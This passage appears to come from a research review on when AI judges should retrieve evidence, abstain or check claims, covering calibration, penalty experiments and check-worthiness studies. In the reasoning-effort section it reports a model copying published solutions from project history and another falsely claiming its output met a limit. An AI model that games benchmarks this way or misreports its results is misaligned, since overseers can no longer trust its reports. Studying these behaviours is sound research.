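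The trigger's 1.6-point lead over always retrieving is hard to attribute to good choices about when to retrieve. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.5's trigger fired for all 500 questions, yet it scored 1.5 points higher than the run that always retrieved. Since no question was skipped, the difference must come from something else, such as random variation between runs. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, the trigger was significantly better than always retrieving in two and significantly worse in one. The AUROC is better evidence because it relates confidence to the measured benefit of retrieval on each question and doesn't depend on a separate run of the trigger.

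The cutoffs also show that a confidence score means little by itself. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had the same cutoff, which triggered retrieval whenever the model's stated confidence was below 100%, but GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.5% of questions and Gemini for 62.8%. A developer who replaced one judge with another and kept the cutoff could change the number of checks by more than half.

Dong and colleagues put the requirement for a trigger into a formula. Let D be +1 if a search rescues an answer, −1 if it harms it and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the trigger selects the question and 0 if not. Then

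accuracy with the trigger − accuracy with the same number of random searches = Cov(S, D).

Suppose that searching for all of 100 questions would rescue 20 answers and harm 10. Searching for a random half would gain 5 right answers on average. If the half a trigger selects contains 15 of the rescues and 3 of the harms, searching for that half gains 12, so the trigger does 7 points better than random selection. How well the trigger identifies wrong answers affects the formula's result only through D.

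They then looked only at questions where reading a passage changed whether the answer was right, and tested whether low confidence distinguished the answers the passage corrected from those it made wrong. It did moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74 in seven settings. For the choice between one passage and five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58. A judge's initial doubt may therefore help it decide whether to look something up, but not whether to keep reading after the first source.

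The trigger was most useful when searches were scarce. If the system could read only one passage for every two questions, choosing by confidence beat every policy that ignored confidence, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a larger budget, the trigger had a clear advantage only with Wikipedia, where passages often turned correct answers into wrong ones. With the pools, reading two or three passages for every question worked as well or better.

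Asking for confidence also takes time, because the model has to answer from memory first. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this first answer took about 107 milliseconds, and answering with one Wikipedia passage took 132, including the search. The trigger therefore saved time only if it skipped at least 81% of the searches. Once Dong and colleagues included the time for the first answer, the trigger kept its advantage in three of the seven settings. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, the trigger retrieved 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens. A network that reads the model's internal state before the model answers would avoid most of this overhead, but it needs access to that state.

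### Calibration and repeated retrieval

Dong and colleagues found that calibrating the confidence scores changed none of the decisions they examined, because they had chosen their cutoffs from past cases. Calibration can change decisions when someone fixes the cutoff in advance, for example by setting a system to answer when its confidence score is at least 70%.

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested exactly this rule on three models. The method keeps everything fixed except the confidence score:

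1. For each question, the experimenter prepares three batches of passages, which mix relevant evidence with distractors.
2. The model answers with no evidence and again after each batch, and the experimenter stores every answer with its stated confidence.
3. A program replays the stored answers. It gives the current answer if confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise moves on to the next batch. If confidence is still below 0.7 after the third batch, it withholds the answer.
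4. The program replays the same answers with calibrated confidence, which comes from a curve fitted to other questions that the model answered without evidence.

If a model outputs a confidence of 0.75 but is right only half the time at that level, the program answers when it uses the raw score but fetches more evidence when it uses the calibrated score of 0.50. The table shows how the results changed when calibrated confidence replaced raw confidence.

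| Model and questions | Coverage | Right when it answered | Right overall | Batches read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100% → 56% | 42% → 83% | 42% → 46% | 0.1 → 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 100% → 89% | 71% → 89% | 71% → 79% | 0.4 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 100% → 95% | 61% → 80% | 61% → 76% | 0.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 100% → 7% | 16% → 46% | 16% → 3% | 0.3 → 2.9 |
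| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91% → 36% | 50% → 80% | 46% → 29% | 1.2 → 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95% → 65% | 44% → 60% | 42% → 39% | 1.1 → 2.1 |

Calibration raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by 16 to 41 points in all six cases. On MuSiQue, though, the calibrated system withheld so many answers that the share of all questions it got right fell for every model.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With raw confidence, Mistral answered 15.9% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and 83.8% incorrectly. With calibrated confidence, it answered 3.3% correctly and 4.0% incorrectly. If withholding an answer does no harm and retrieval is free, the calibrated version is better whenever a wrong answer does more than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good. For most judges, the harm from a wrong answer would be well over that threshold.

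But a policy that ignored confidence had higher overall accuracy than either version. Mistral got 55% of the MuSiQue questions right when it read all three batches and always answered. The calibrated system read nearly all of the same evidence, 2.9 batches on average, but withheld its answer to 93% of the questions, evidently because its confidence after reading was far too low.

Chhikara traces this to the calibration curve, which he fitted to answers given without any evidence. For Mistral, the curve reduced the expected calibration error from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points before retrieval and from 27.3 to 16.7 after two batches, but raised it from 15.4 to 23.0 after the third. The curve also raised the error after the third batch for the other two models. A stated confidence of 90% may be unreliable when the model answers from memory but much more reliable when it has the relevant passages,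 so the same correction can't suit both. A judge that may search several times would need a separate curve for each stage.

Even a well-calibrated score for the current answer would not be enough to predict whether the next batch of evidence will help, because it contains no information about what that batch holds. Across all stored steps, one more batch corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and made a right one wrong 3.6% of the time. These averages favour retrieval, but the effect varied widely between steps. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B got 78% right after the first batch, 77% after the second and 89% after the third. The other two models showed the same pattern, so it seems to come from how the experimenter divided up the evidence.

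The prepared batches always include the relevant evidence, so retrieval with a real search engine would probably correct fewer answers. The experiment is better evidence of how the two scores compare than of how much retrieval helps.

### Uncertainty after a search

After searching, a judge has to decide whether to trust its new verdict. The judge tested by Badshah and colleagues abstains if it is still too unsure. Its uncertainty fell after the search for 68% to 85% of items. Uncertainty rose most often on HotpotQA, where search results covered only part of a question or disagreed with one another.

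A fall in uncertainty after retrieval is reassuring only if the retrieved text justifies it. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested seven uncertainty scores on answers with and without retrieved text, including semantic entropy and the score that Badshah and colleagues used, and found that almost any text lowered the scores. On PopQA, a deliberately irrelevant document lowered the average semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B from 4.86 to 4.37, and a relevant one lowered it to 3.19. For Mistral 7B, the irrelevant document made ten sampled answers agree with each other almost as much as the relevant one did. A measure of how much the answers differed fell from 0.48 without a document to 0.05 with the irrelevant document and 0.03 with the relevant one.

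Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions that a sensible uncertainty score should meet. In one of their examples, if a model says Manchester United's stadium is Wembley Stadium and sticks to that answer after reading a page that gives the correct name, Old Trafford, its uncertainty should rise. The table shows how the semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B changed on PopQA. The first four rows use an ordinary keyword search and the last uses an irrelevant document.

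| Answer before and after reading | Uncertainty should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then the same | Fall | 3.78 | 3.21 |
| Wrong, then the same | Rise | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| Wrong, then right | Fall | 4.89 | 3.02 |
| Right, then wrong | Rise | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| Unchanged, with an irrelevant document | Stay about the same | 3.90 | 4.32 |

In the fourth row, the search replaced right answers with wrong ones, and the model was less uncertain about the wrong answers than it had been about the right ones. If a judge behaved the same way, checking its uncertainty after the search would not catch these errors.

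The conditions assume that the retrieved text is correct, which an ordinary search doesn't guarantee. If a page supports a wrong answer, it is reasonable for the model's uncertainty to fall. But the scores also failed when a separate language model judged whether the text contradicted the answer, so this assumption doesn't seem to explain the whole result. Both tested models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may respond better to what they read.

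The scores improved when the researchers adjusted them for whether the retrieved text supported the answer, as measured by MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The adjustment added information about whether the evidence supported the answer, which the model's own probabilities had not reliably reflected.

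### A rule that looks for missing evidence

A trigger can also depend only on whether the available evidence is enough to settle the answer, regardless of confidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested such a rule on artificial tasks. In one type of task, the model sees a table of five candidates with one value missing, and has to name the only candidate that meets every condition or report that the table doesn't establish an answer. The model is told that missing means unknown, that it must not guess, and that it may make one tool call, which would reveal the value.

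Suppose a candidate needs a "yes" in all three columns to qualify. Ana has three, Ben has two and a missing value, and the others have at least one "no". Ana is the only one who qualifies if Ben's missing value is "no", but if it is "yes", both qualify, so there is no single answer. A model that answers "Ana" without looking up the value has made an unsupported claim, even if it turns out to be right.

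Qwen3-32B made such claims in 33 of 512 responses. Gemma 4 31B made none, because it called the tool every time. The test contained no tables that were already complete, so this result doesn't show whether Gemma can decide when to check or would always call the tool. Qwen's failures were partly due to chance, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced one did so in only one of two attempts.

Bronder then returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 claims occurred and continued the conversation with three different tool replies. The replies had the same format and length and differed in a single character:

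| Tool reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | The model withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for the answer | The model kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information | The model kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The empty reply separates the effect of evidence from the effect of being asked to continue. An extra turn never led Qwen to reconsider, so a judge's developer could not fix this failure just by giving the model one.

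The detection rule works on the final answer and the visible table:

1. The program tries each permitted value for the missing entry and works out the correct answer for each.
2. If the correct answer is the same every time, the missing value doesn't matter and the program does nothing.
3. If the correct answers differ and the model has given a definite answer, the program makes the tool call and lets the model answer again.

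If Ben also had a "no" in another column, for instance, his missing value couldn't change the result, so the rule wouldn't trigger. The rule applies the principle that information has value only if it can change a decision. It doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it uses no confidence score, so it catches errors made with high confidence as easily as those made with low confidence.

In a separate test on 64 tables with a missing value that mattered, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which 10 were wrong and 11 happened to be right. The rule added 21 calls, which corrected all 10 errors and left the other 11 answers unchanged, so the number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64. Each extra call prevented about half an error, so by the checking rule the calls were worthwhile if preventing an error was worth more than about two calls. That ratio reflects the test's design, which paired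 every table with one hidden value that made the model's answer right and another that made it wrong. If the missing value rarely changed the answer in practice, the rule would make many more calls for each error it caught.

The results come from two models, each with one set of settings, and two closely related kinds of artificial task. Every correction Bronder observed was a withdrawal, so it isn't known whether evidence would also lead a model from "not established" to a definite answer. He also didn't measure how often the rule would trigger needlessly in ordinary use.

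The rule would suit a judge with explicit criteria. For example, a judge that decides whether a refund was valid may know that the answer depends on the purchase date and on whether the box was open. If the date is missing and could change the verdict, a program can detect that and fetch it. For a claim in ordinary prose, there is no list of missing facts and no formula for turning facts into a verdict, so a language model would have to work out which facts could change the answer, and it could overlook some.

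Bronder's tool could always supply the missing value. For the claim about the neighbour's dog, the rule would trigger a search because the missing fact could change the verdict, even though no search could find it. The rule would also trigger a check for a trivial date as readily as for a drug dose. A judge using it would still need separate estimates of whether a claim can be checked and how much an error would matter.

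## Experiments that change the cost of being wrong

Under the checking rule, a judge should need less uncertainty to check a drug dose than a date, because a wrong verdict on the dose does more harm. Researchers can test whether language models behave this way by keeping the questions fixed and changing the stated penalty for a mistake. Nearly all of these experiments let the model answer or abstain but not call a tool, so they provide only indirect evidence about checking.

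### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.91 at λ = 10 and 0.99 at λ = 100. It falls if abstaining also carries a penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deducts 2 points for refusing an answerable question, which lowers the threshold at λ = 10 to (10 − 2)/11, or 0.73. A judge that abstains would face a similar penalty, because it usually passes the case to a person.

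Abstaining is mathematically a special case of checking. It never leaves an error behind, so e = 0, and it gives up the one point that a right answer would have earned, so c = 1. A wrong answer scores 1 + λ points less than a right one, so L = 1 + λ. With these values, the checking rule is to abstain when u > 1/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold.

Both decisions therefore require a model to tolerate less uncertainty as mistakes become more serious, and a model that doesn't do this when it can abstain may well not do it when it can search. The experiments can't show whether a model considers how much a search would help, because abstaining always removes the error. Models may also treat the two options differently because developers train them to call tools far more often than to abstain.

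### Stated penalties hardly change behaviour

The most direct test is RiskEval, from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked them either to answer with a confidence level or to abstain. The test used very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

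The models' abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On GPQA, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 0.68 at penalties of 10 or more, where the confidence threshold for answering is at least 0.91. Given its stated confidence, it should have abstained on almost every question, but its decisions matched that confidence on only 0.5% of questions. Telling the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

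The researchers then had a program make the decision, withholding the model's answer if its stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table gives average scores for penalties of 10 or more, with each score divided by 1 + λ so that large penalties don't dominate the average. Always abstaining scores 0, and the best possible score at λ = 10 is only 0.09.

| Model and questions | Model decides | Program decides |
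|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini, GSM8K | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HLE | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GSM8K | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The program improved all ten models' scores on HLE, but none scored better than a system that never answers. Most of the gain came from answering less, so it is weak evidence on whether stated confidence picks out the right questions to answer. The program can also slightly lower the score of an underconfident model. GPT-5-nano's confidence on GSM8K averaged 0.81, well below its accuracy, and its score fell from 0.005 to 0.002 because the program withheld correct answers.

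### Confidence should ignore the stakes

Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, and a good probability estimate shouldn't. The chance of rain tomorrow is the same whether someone is planning a walk or an outdoor wedding. But rain would do more damage to the wedding, so it makes sense to decide on a tent at a lower chance of rain.

If a judge lowered its confidence to be careful, a program that applies the threshold would count the stakes twice, once in the confidence and once in the threshold. Suppose an answer has a 93% chance of being right and the penalty is 10. The program should release it, since 0.93 is above the threshold of 0.91. If the judge reports 0.85 because of the penalty, the program withholds the answer. The failures in RiskEval came from the step from confidence to action, along with some very poor confidence estimates on HLE.

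### Confidence does drive abstention

Models seem to use their confidence when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and computed confidence from the probabilities of the options. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

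GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty or wording did, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. It did not choose very well which questions to skip, though. Right answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%, and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%, so abstaining improved the overall result only if the penalty for a wrong answer was at least 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

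To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed it inside Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal activations on questions where it was confident, subtracted the average for questions where it was not, and added or removed the resulting vector while the model worked on new questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came through the change in confidence, and a quarter through a change in how the model acted at a given level of confidence.

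In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to answer if they were more than T% confident and otherwise to choose option 5. The models abstained more as T rose, but they followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already chose option 5 half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

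Option 5 in this experiment meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a check. The tested model never received any advice, and there was no penalty for asking. Taken literally, the offer gave a reason to ask every time, which might explain some of GPT-4o's caution.

These results are compatible with RiskEval. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, while the RiskEval prompt stated a penalty and the model had to work out the threshold itself. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and prompts turn out to matter a great deal.

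### Wording matters more than the number

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. The scoring rule gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A t of 0.75 corresponds to λ = 3, and a t of 0.9 to λ = 9. The main tests covered 12 versions of four small open models, each saved at three stages of training.

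At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but the rates of four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also changed by at most 3.4 points.

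Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence. He showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give that answer. A model told "70%" should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention on real questions still rose by only about three points. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt may still not compare its own confidence with a threshold.

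Large commercial models adjust more to changes in t, according to earlier work by Kalai and colleagues that Moon summarises. Four frontier models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all still scored below a system that always abstains.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 15,000 questions, each with its own cost of error. Language models ranked the questions by how much harm a mistake would do. For half of the questions, the correct response is to refuse, for example because the question rests on a false premise. The tested models never saw the costs, so they had to judge the stakes themselves.

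Four of the models also answered with different instructions. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, with each mistake weighted by its cost.

| Model | No instruction | Hint about refusing | Asked to weigh the risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

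A general hint about refusing helped all four models. Asking them to consider the risk of each question helped two a lot and the other two hardly at all. Half the questions in the set call for refusal, so anything that makes a model refuse more tends to help. Even the larger gains therefore don't show that the models distinguished serious mistakes from minor ones. Adding "be careful, this is important" to a judge's prompt would be an unreliable way to make it check important claims more often.

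### A weak signal or a badly placed threshold

A judge that checks the wrong things may be unable to tell which verdicts need a check, or it may be able to tell but be too willing or too reluctant to act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people respond to faint signals, separates these two faults. Let H be the share of cases needing action in which the judge acts, and F the share of the other cases in which it acts anyway. Then

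sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%). Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells the cases apart. A positive criterion means that it is reluctant to act.

| Judge | Checks when needed | Checks when not needed | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
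| D | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1 | −0.5 |
| E | 50% | 16% | 67% | 1 | +0.5 |

These two invented judges are equally accurate when half the verdicts need a check, but they suit different work. If the penalty is 1 point for either a missed check or a needless one, both judges lose 33 points per 100 verdicts. If the penalty for a missed check rises to 10, D loses 105 points and E loses 258. E could do as well as D with its current uncertainty signal if it used a lower threshold for checking.

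Real models differ in the same way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two small models with 65% and 64% accuracy on When2Call, a test of deciding whether to call a tool. Gemma 2 9B rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

They measured both quantities in 44 open models with questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a room that is very dry or dangerously wet. Larger models in a family were generally more sensitive. The criterion depended less on size, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral.

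The criterion was also easy to move. Adding a vector to the January 2025 Mistral model's activations raised its tool calls on When2Call from 37% to 55% of examples, while its accuracy fell by three points. The researchers then trained four models to imitate versions of themselves with such a vector added. All four became more likely to act on every other benchmark with usable results, and their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity on the physical questions but not on other tests.

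Dong and colleagues didn't vary the cost of an error, but their results suggest that a developer could make a judge check more readily when stakes are high without improving its uncertainty signal. Many of the extra checks would be needless, and no threshold can make up for a signal that carries little information. In RiskEval, GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 0.91 on HLE while its calibration error was 0.84, so it was probably right less than a tenth of the time. Even when the program applied the threshold, the model scored −0.169.

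### Training a model to follow a requested threshold

Training might make models follow a threshold even if prompts don't. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on questions that came with a requested threshold τ. The reward was 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above τ. Control models were trained on the same prompts, but their rewards always used τ = 0.75.

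Making the reward depend on τ brought no reliable gain over the fixed-reward control. When the requested threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, two values that weren't in the training prompts, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points with the τ-dependent reward and 2.2 with the fixed reward.

The training method may be part of the cause, because it samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the average of the others. Suppose it samples four answers, two right and two wrong. At τ = 0.65 the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65, and at τ = 0.85 they are 0.15 and −0.85. After the comparison, right answers get +0.67 and wrong ones −0.67 at both thresholds. The threshold affects the result only if some of the sampled responses are abstentions.

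Averaged over the two thresholds, a separate selector worked better than the original model's own estimate, which had been adjusted on other questions. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a second copy to estimate whether each of the original model's answers was right. A program then released only the answers whose estimate was above τ.

| Questions | Estimate from | Questions answered | Wrong when answered | Score |
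|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original model | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Original model | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the system with the selector answered about 41% of questions at a threshold of 0.65 and 21% at 0.85, a far larger change than the reinforcement learning produced. On NQ-Open, the system would still have scored better by never answering. The selector was trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, and its estimates were too high on NQ-Open. Exact matching also marked some valid answers as wrong, but correcting the errors a reviewer found didn't bring the score above zero.

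Moon found the same weakness in a program that applied the threshold to a calibrated estimate. At t = 0.5, the program did better than the prompt with "I abstain" when it was calibrated on the same kind of questions. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA, it did worse on PopQA than always abstaining at t = 0.75. Moving the threshold from the judge into a program lets a developer control how many verdicts the judge gives, but the developer still needs cases with known answers from the judge's actual work to calibrate the estimate.

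Moon also trained an OLMo 3 model directly on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it hadn't been trained on. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions at 0.75. The same kind of training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which scored higher at an unseen threshold than it would have by always abstaining, so the failures may be specific to the OLMo model.

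Even when training a model to abstain reduces its errors, the reason may be better answers rather than better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares TruthRL, a model trained to abstain, with a model that lacked this training and whose least certain answers were withheld by a program. When both models answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions, the program, using a good uncertainty score, picked out wrong answers as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still made fewer errors because training had improved its answers.

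### More effort brings more checks everywhere

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which is a more practical way to request care. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels and counted how often they planned or ran checks of their own work. On a set of programming tasks, all eight checked more at high effort, both on tasks they passed at either level and on tasks they failed at either level.

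On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model solves by typing commands, Claude Sonnet 5's checks per task rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Most of the extra checking therefore went to work that was already good enough. The counts come from at most 30 tasks per benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the labelling for all eight models, including itself.

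Higher effort usually led to more solved tasks, but not always. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from the "high" setting to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task ran once per level, so some of these changes are due to chance. In one failure at the highest effort, the model reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test found that it didn't.

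More tool use doesn't always mean more checking, either. On the original version of the programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the published solution in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh" effort.

Sun and colleagues started the model at its lowest effort setting and retried at the highest only after an outside test had rejected the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. But the method needs a reliable test of correctness, and people usually turn to an AI judge because they don't have one.

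### The missing experiment on stakes and tool calls

No published experiment appears to vary the consequences of an error and count how often a model calls a tool. The effort setting changes how hard a model works, but not the consequences of a mistake. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) instead offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. The offers had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the models could neither abstain nor look anything up.

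A useful experiment would include claims that a tool can settle and claims that it can't. With the invented figures used earlier, checking the obscure date is worthwhile once a wrong verdict costs about 3 times as much as the check. The threshold is 25 times for the drug dose and 100 times for the contested interpretation. If the experimenter raised the cost of an error from 1 to 50 times that of a check for all three claims, a judge that followed the checking rule would start checking the date and the dose but still skip the interpretation. A judge that had only become more cautious in general would probably check the interpretation too, perhaps before the other two, because it is least sure about that claim.

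## Studies of real claims: which can be checked and which matter

The penalty experiments gave models a numerical penalty for mistakes. A judge reading an ordinary answer isn't told how much a mistake would matter or which claims it can settle with its tools. Fact-checking researchers have labelled claims for more than a decade by whether they can be checked and whether they matter, without reference to any model's confidence.

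### Verifiable claims and check-worthy claims

A claim is verifiable if evidence could in principle show whether it is true. It is check-worthy if it also matters enough for someone to spend time checking it.

Verifiability is close to checkability but more lenient. The claim about the neighbour's dog is verifiable because a recording would settle it, but a judge with a search engine doesn't have one. Check-worthiness is closer to stakes. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey, points out that a claim can be high on a fact-checker's list and still have no evidence for or against it.

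A common set of working criteria comes from ClaimBuster, an early system for finding claims to check. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) applies it to hate speech:

- a check-worthy factual statement makes a claim that could affect the public, such as a statistic about where abortion clinics are;
- an unimportant factual statement makes a claim that isn't worth a fact-checker's time;
- a non-factual statement makes no factual claim, such as a call to drive a group out of a region.

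*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels each claim's type separately from whether the claim is worth checking. The types include personal experiences, quantities, current laws and predictions. A claim's type roughly indicates whether it can be checked, since a judge can look up a current law but not the outcome of a prediction.

Check-worthiness is the harder of the two to define. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, note that annotators need a more specific criterion, such as potential harm or relevance to policymakers, and that they have to relabel everything if the criterion changes.

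Verifiability is more objective, but judging it can take outside knowledge. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the example "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now". Phineas and Ferb are fictional characters, but a reader who doesn't know this could take them for scientists. Li and colleagues gave their classifiers short summaries of Wikipedia pages about the names in each claim. This improved the detection of verifiable claims in most of their set-ups, though the gains varied. A judge may therefore need to do a small search before it can tell whether a larger search could verify the claim.

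### Claims in real conversations

*WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to extract 121,905 factual claims from ChatGPT's side of 3,000 real conversations, leaving out mathematics and coding. GPT-4.1 then decided which claims were worth checking, using two different prompts. People also labelled 100 claims from each extraction method.

| Extraction method | Claims | Worth checking, human labels | Looser prompt | Stricter prompt |
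|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31,108 | 40% | 68.9% | 33.7% |
| Second | 90,797 | 64% | 91.3% | 51.5% |

Given the same claims, the same model flagged nearly twice as many with one prompt as with the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two human annotators reached 0.67 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, while the published shares imply only about 0.35 and 0.16 between the two prompts.

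Nearly all the disagreement was over claims that only the looser prompt flagged. Those that only the stricter prompt flagged made up less than 1% of each set. The prompts therefore differ mainly in how important a claim has to be to be flagged. The stricter prompt missed 42% to 50% of the claims that people had marked as worth checking, and the looser one missed about 10%.

The choice of method would greatly affect how much checking a judge has to do. The average response has 1.4 claims to check with the first extraction method and the stricter prompt, and 10.9 with the second method and the looser prompt.

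These labels also mix a claim's importance with the need to check it. Joko and colleagues count a claim as check-worthy if someone needs to verify it with an outside source, and they exclude statements such as "Cows drink water". That claim fails because everyone knows it is true, so no one needs to check it. A study comparing uncertainty with stakes would have to label importance separately.

The user's request is a poor guide to which responses need checking. Only a third of the messages asked for information, but responses to creative writing and editing requests also contained factual claims. When one user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, ChatGPT cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist.

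### What a program can certify

A program can run some checks without any judgement. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how often such checks are possible. They tried to predict human preferences in seven fields, for example which code changes a project accepts or which stories readers vote for. Of the 940 program-computed features they used, only 17 certified anything, and all 17 came from running tests on code. Almost all the others were surface statistics such as length.

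They then built executable checks wherever they could. The table shows some of them, with the share of items to which each applied.

| Text | Check | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | The added code parses | 94% |
| Code changes | The project's tests pass | 3.7% |
| Competition mathematics | The final answer matches the key | 46.2% |
| Press releases | Dates and weekdays agree | 50% |
| Press releases | Revenue, income and earnings match the company's filings | 0.6% |
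| Public comments on regulations | The cited legal sections exist | 11–13% |

The figure for short stories on Reddit was 0.4%. Coverage was generally low outside code and mathematics, and the checks that applied widely tended to test something minor. For example, a program can check whether the weekday matches the date in half of all press releases, but a reader is more likely to care about the revenue figure.

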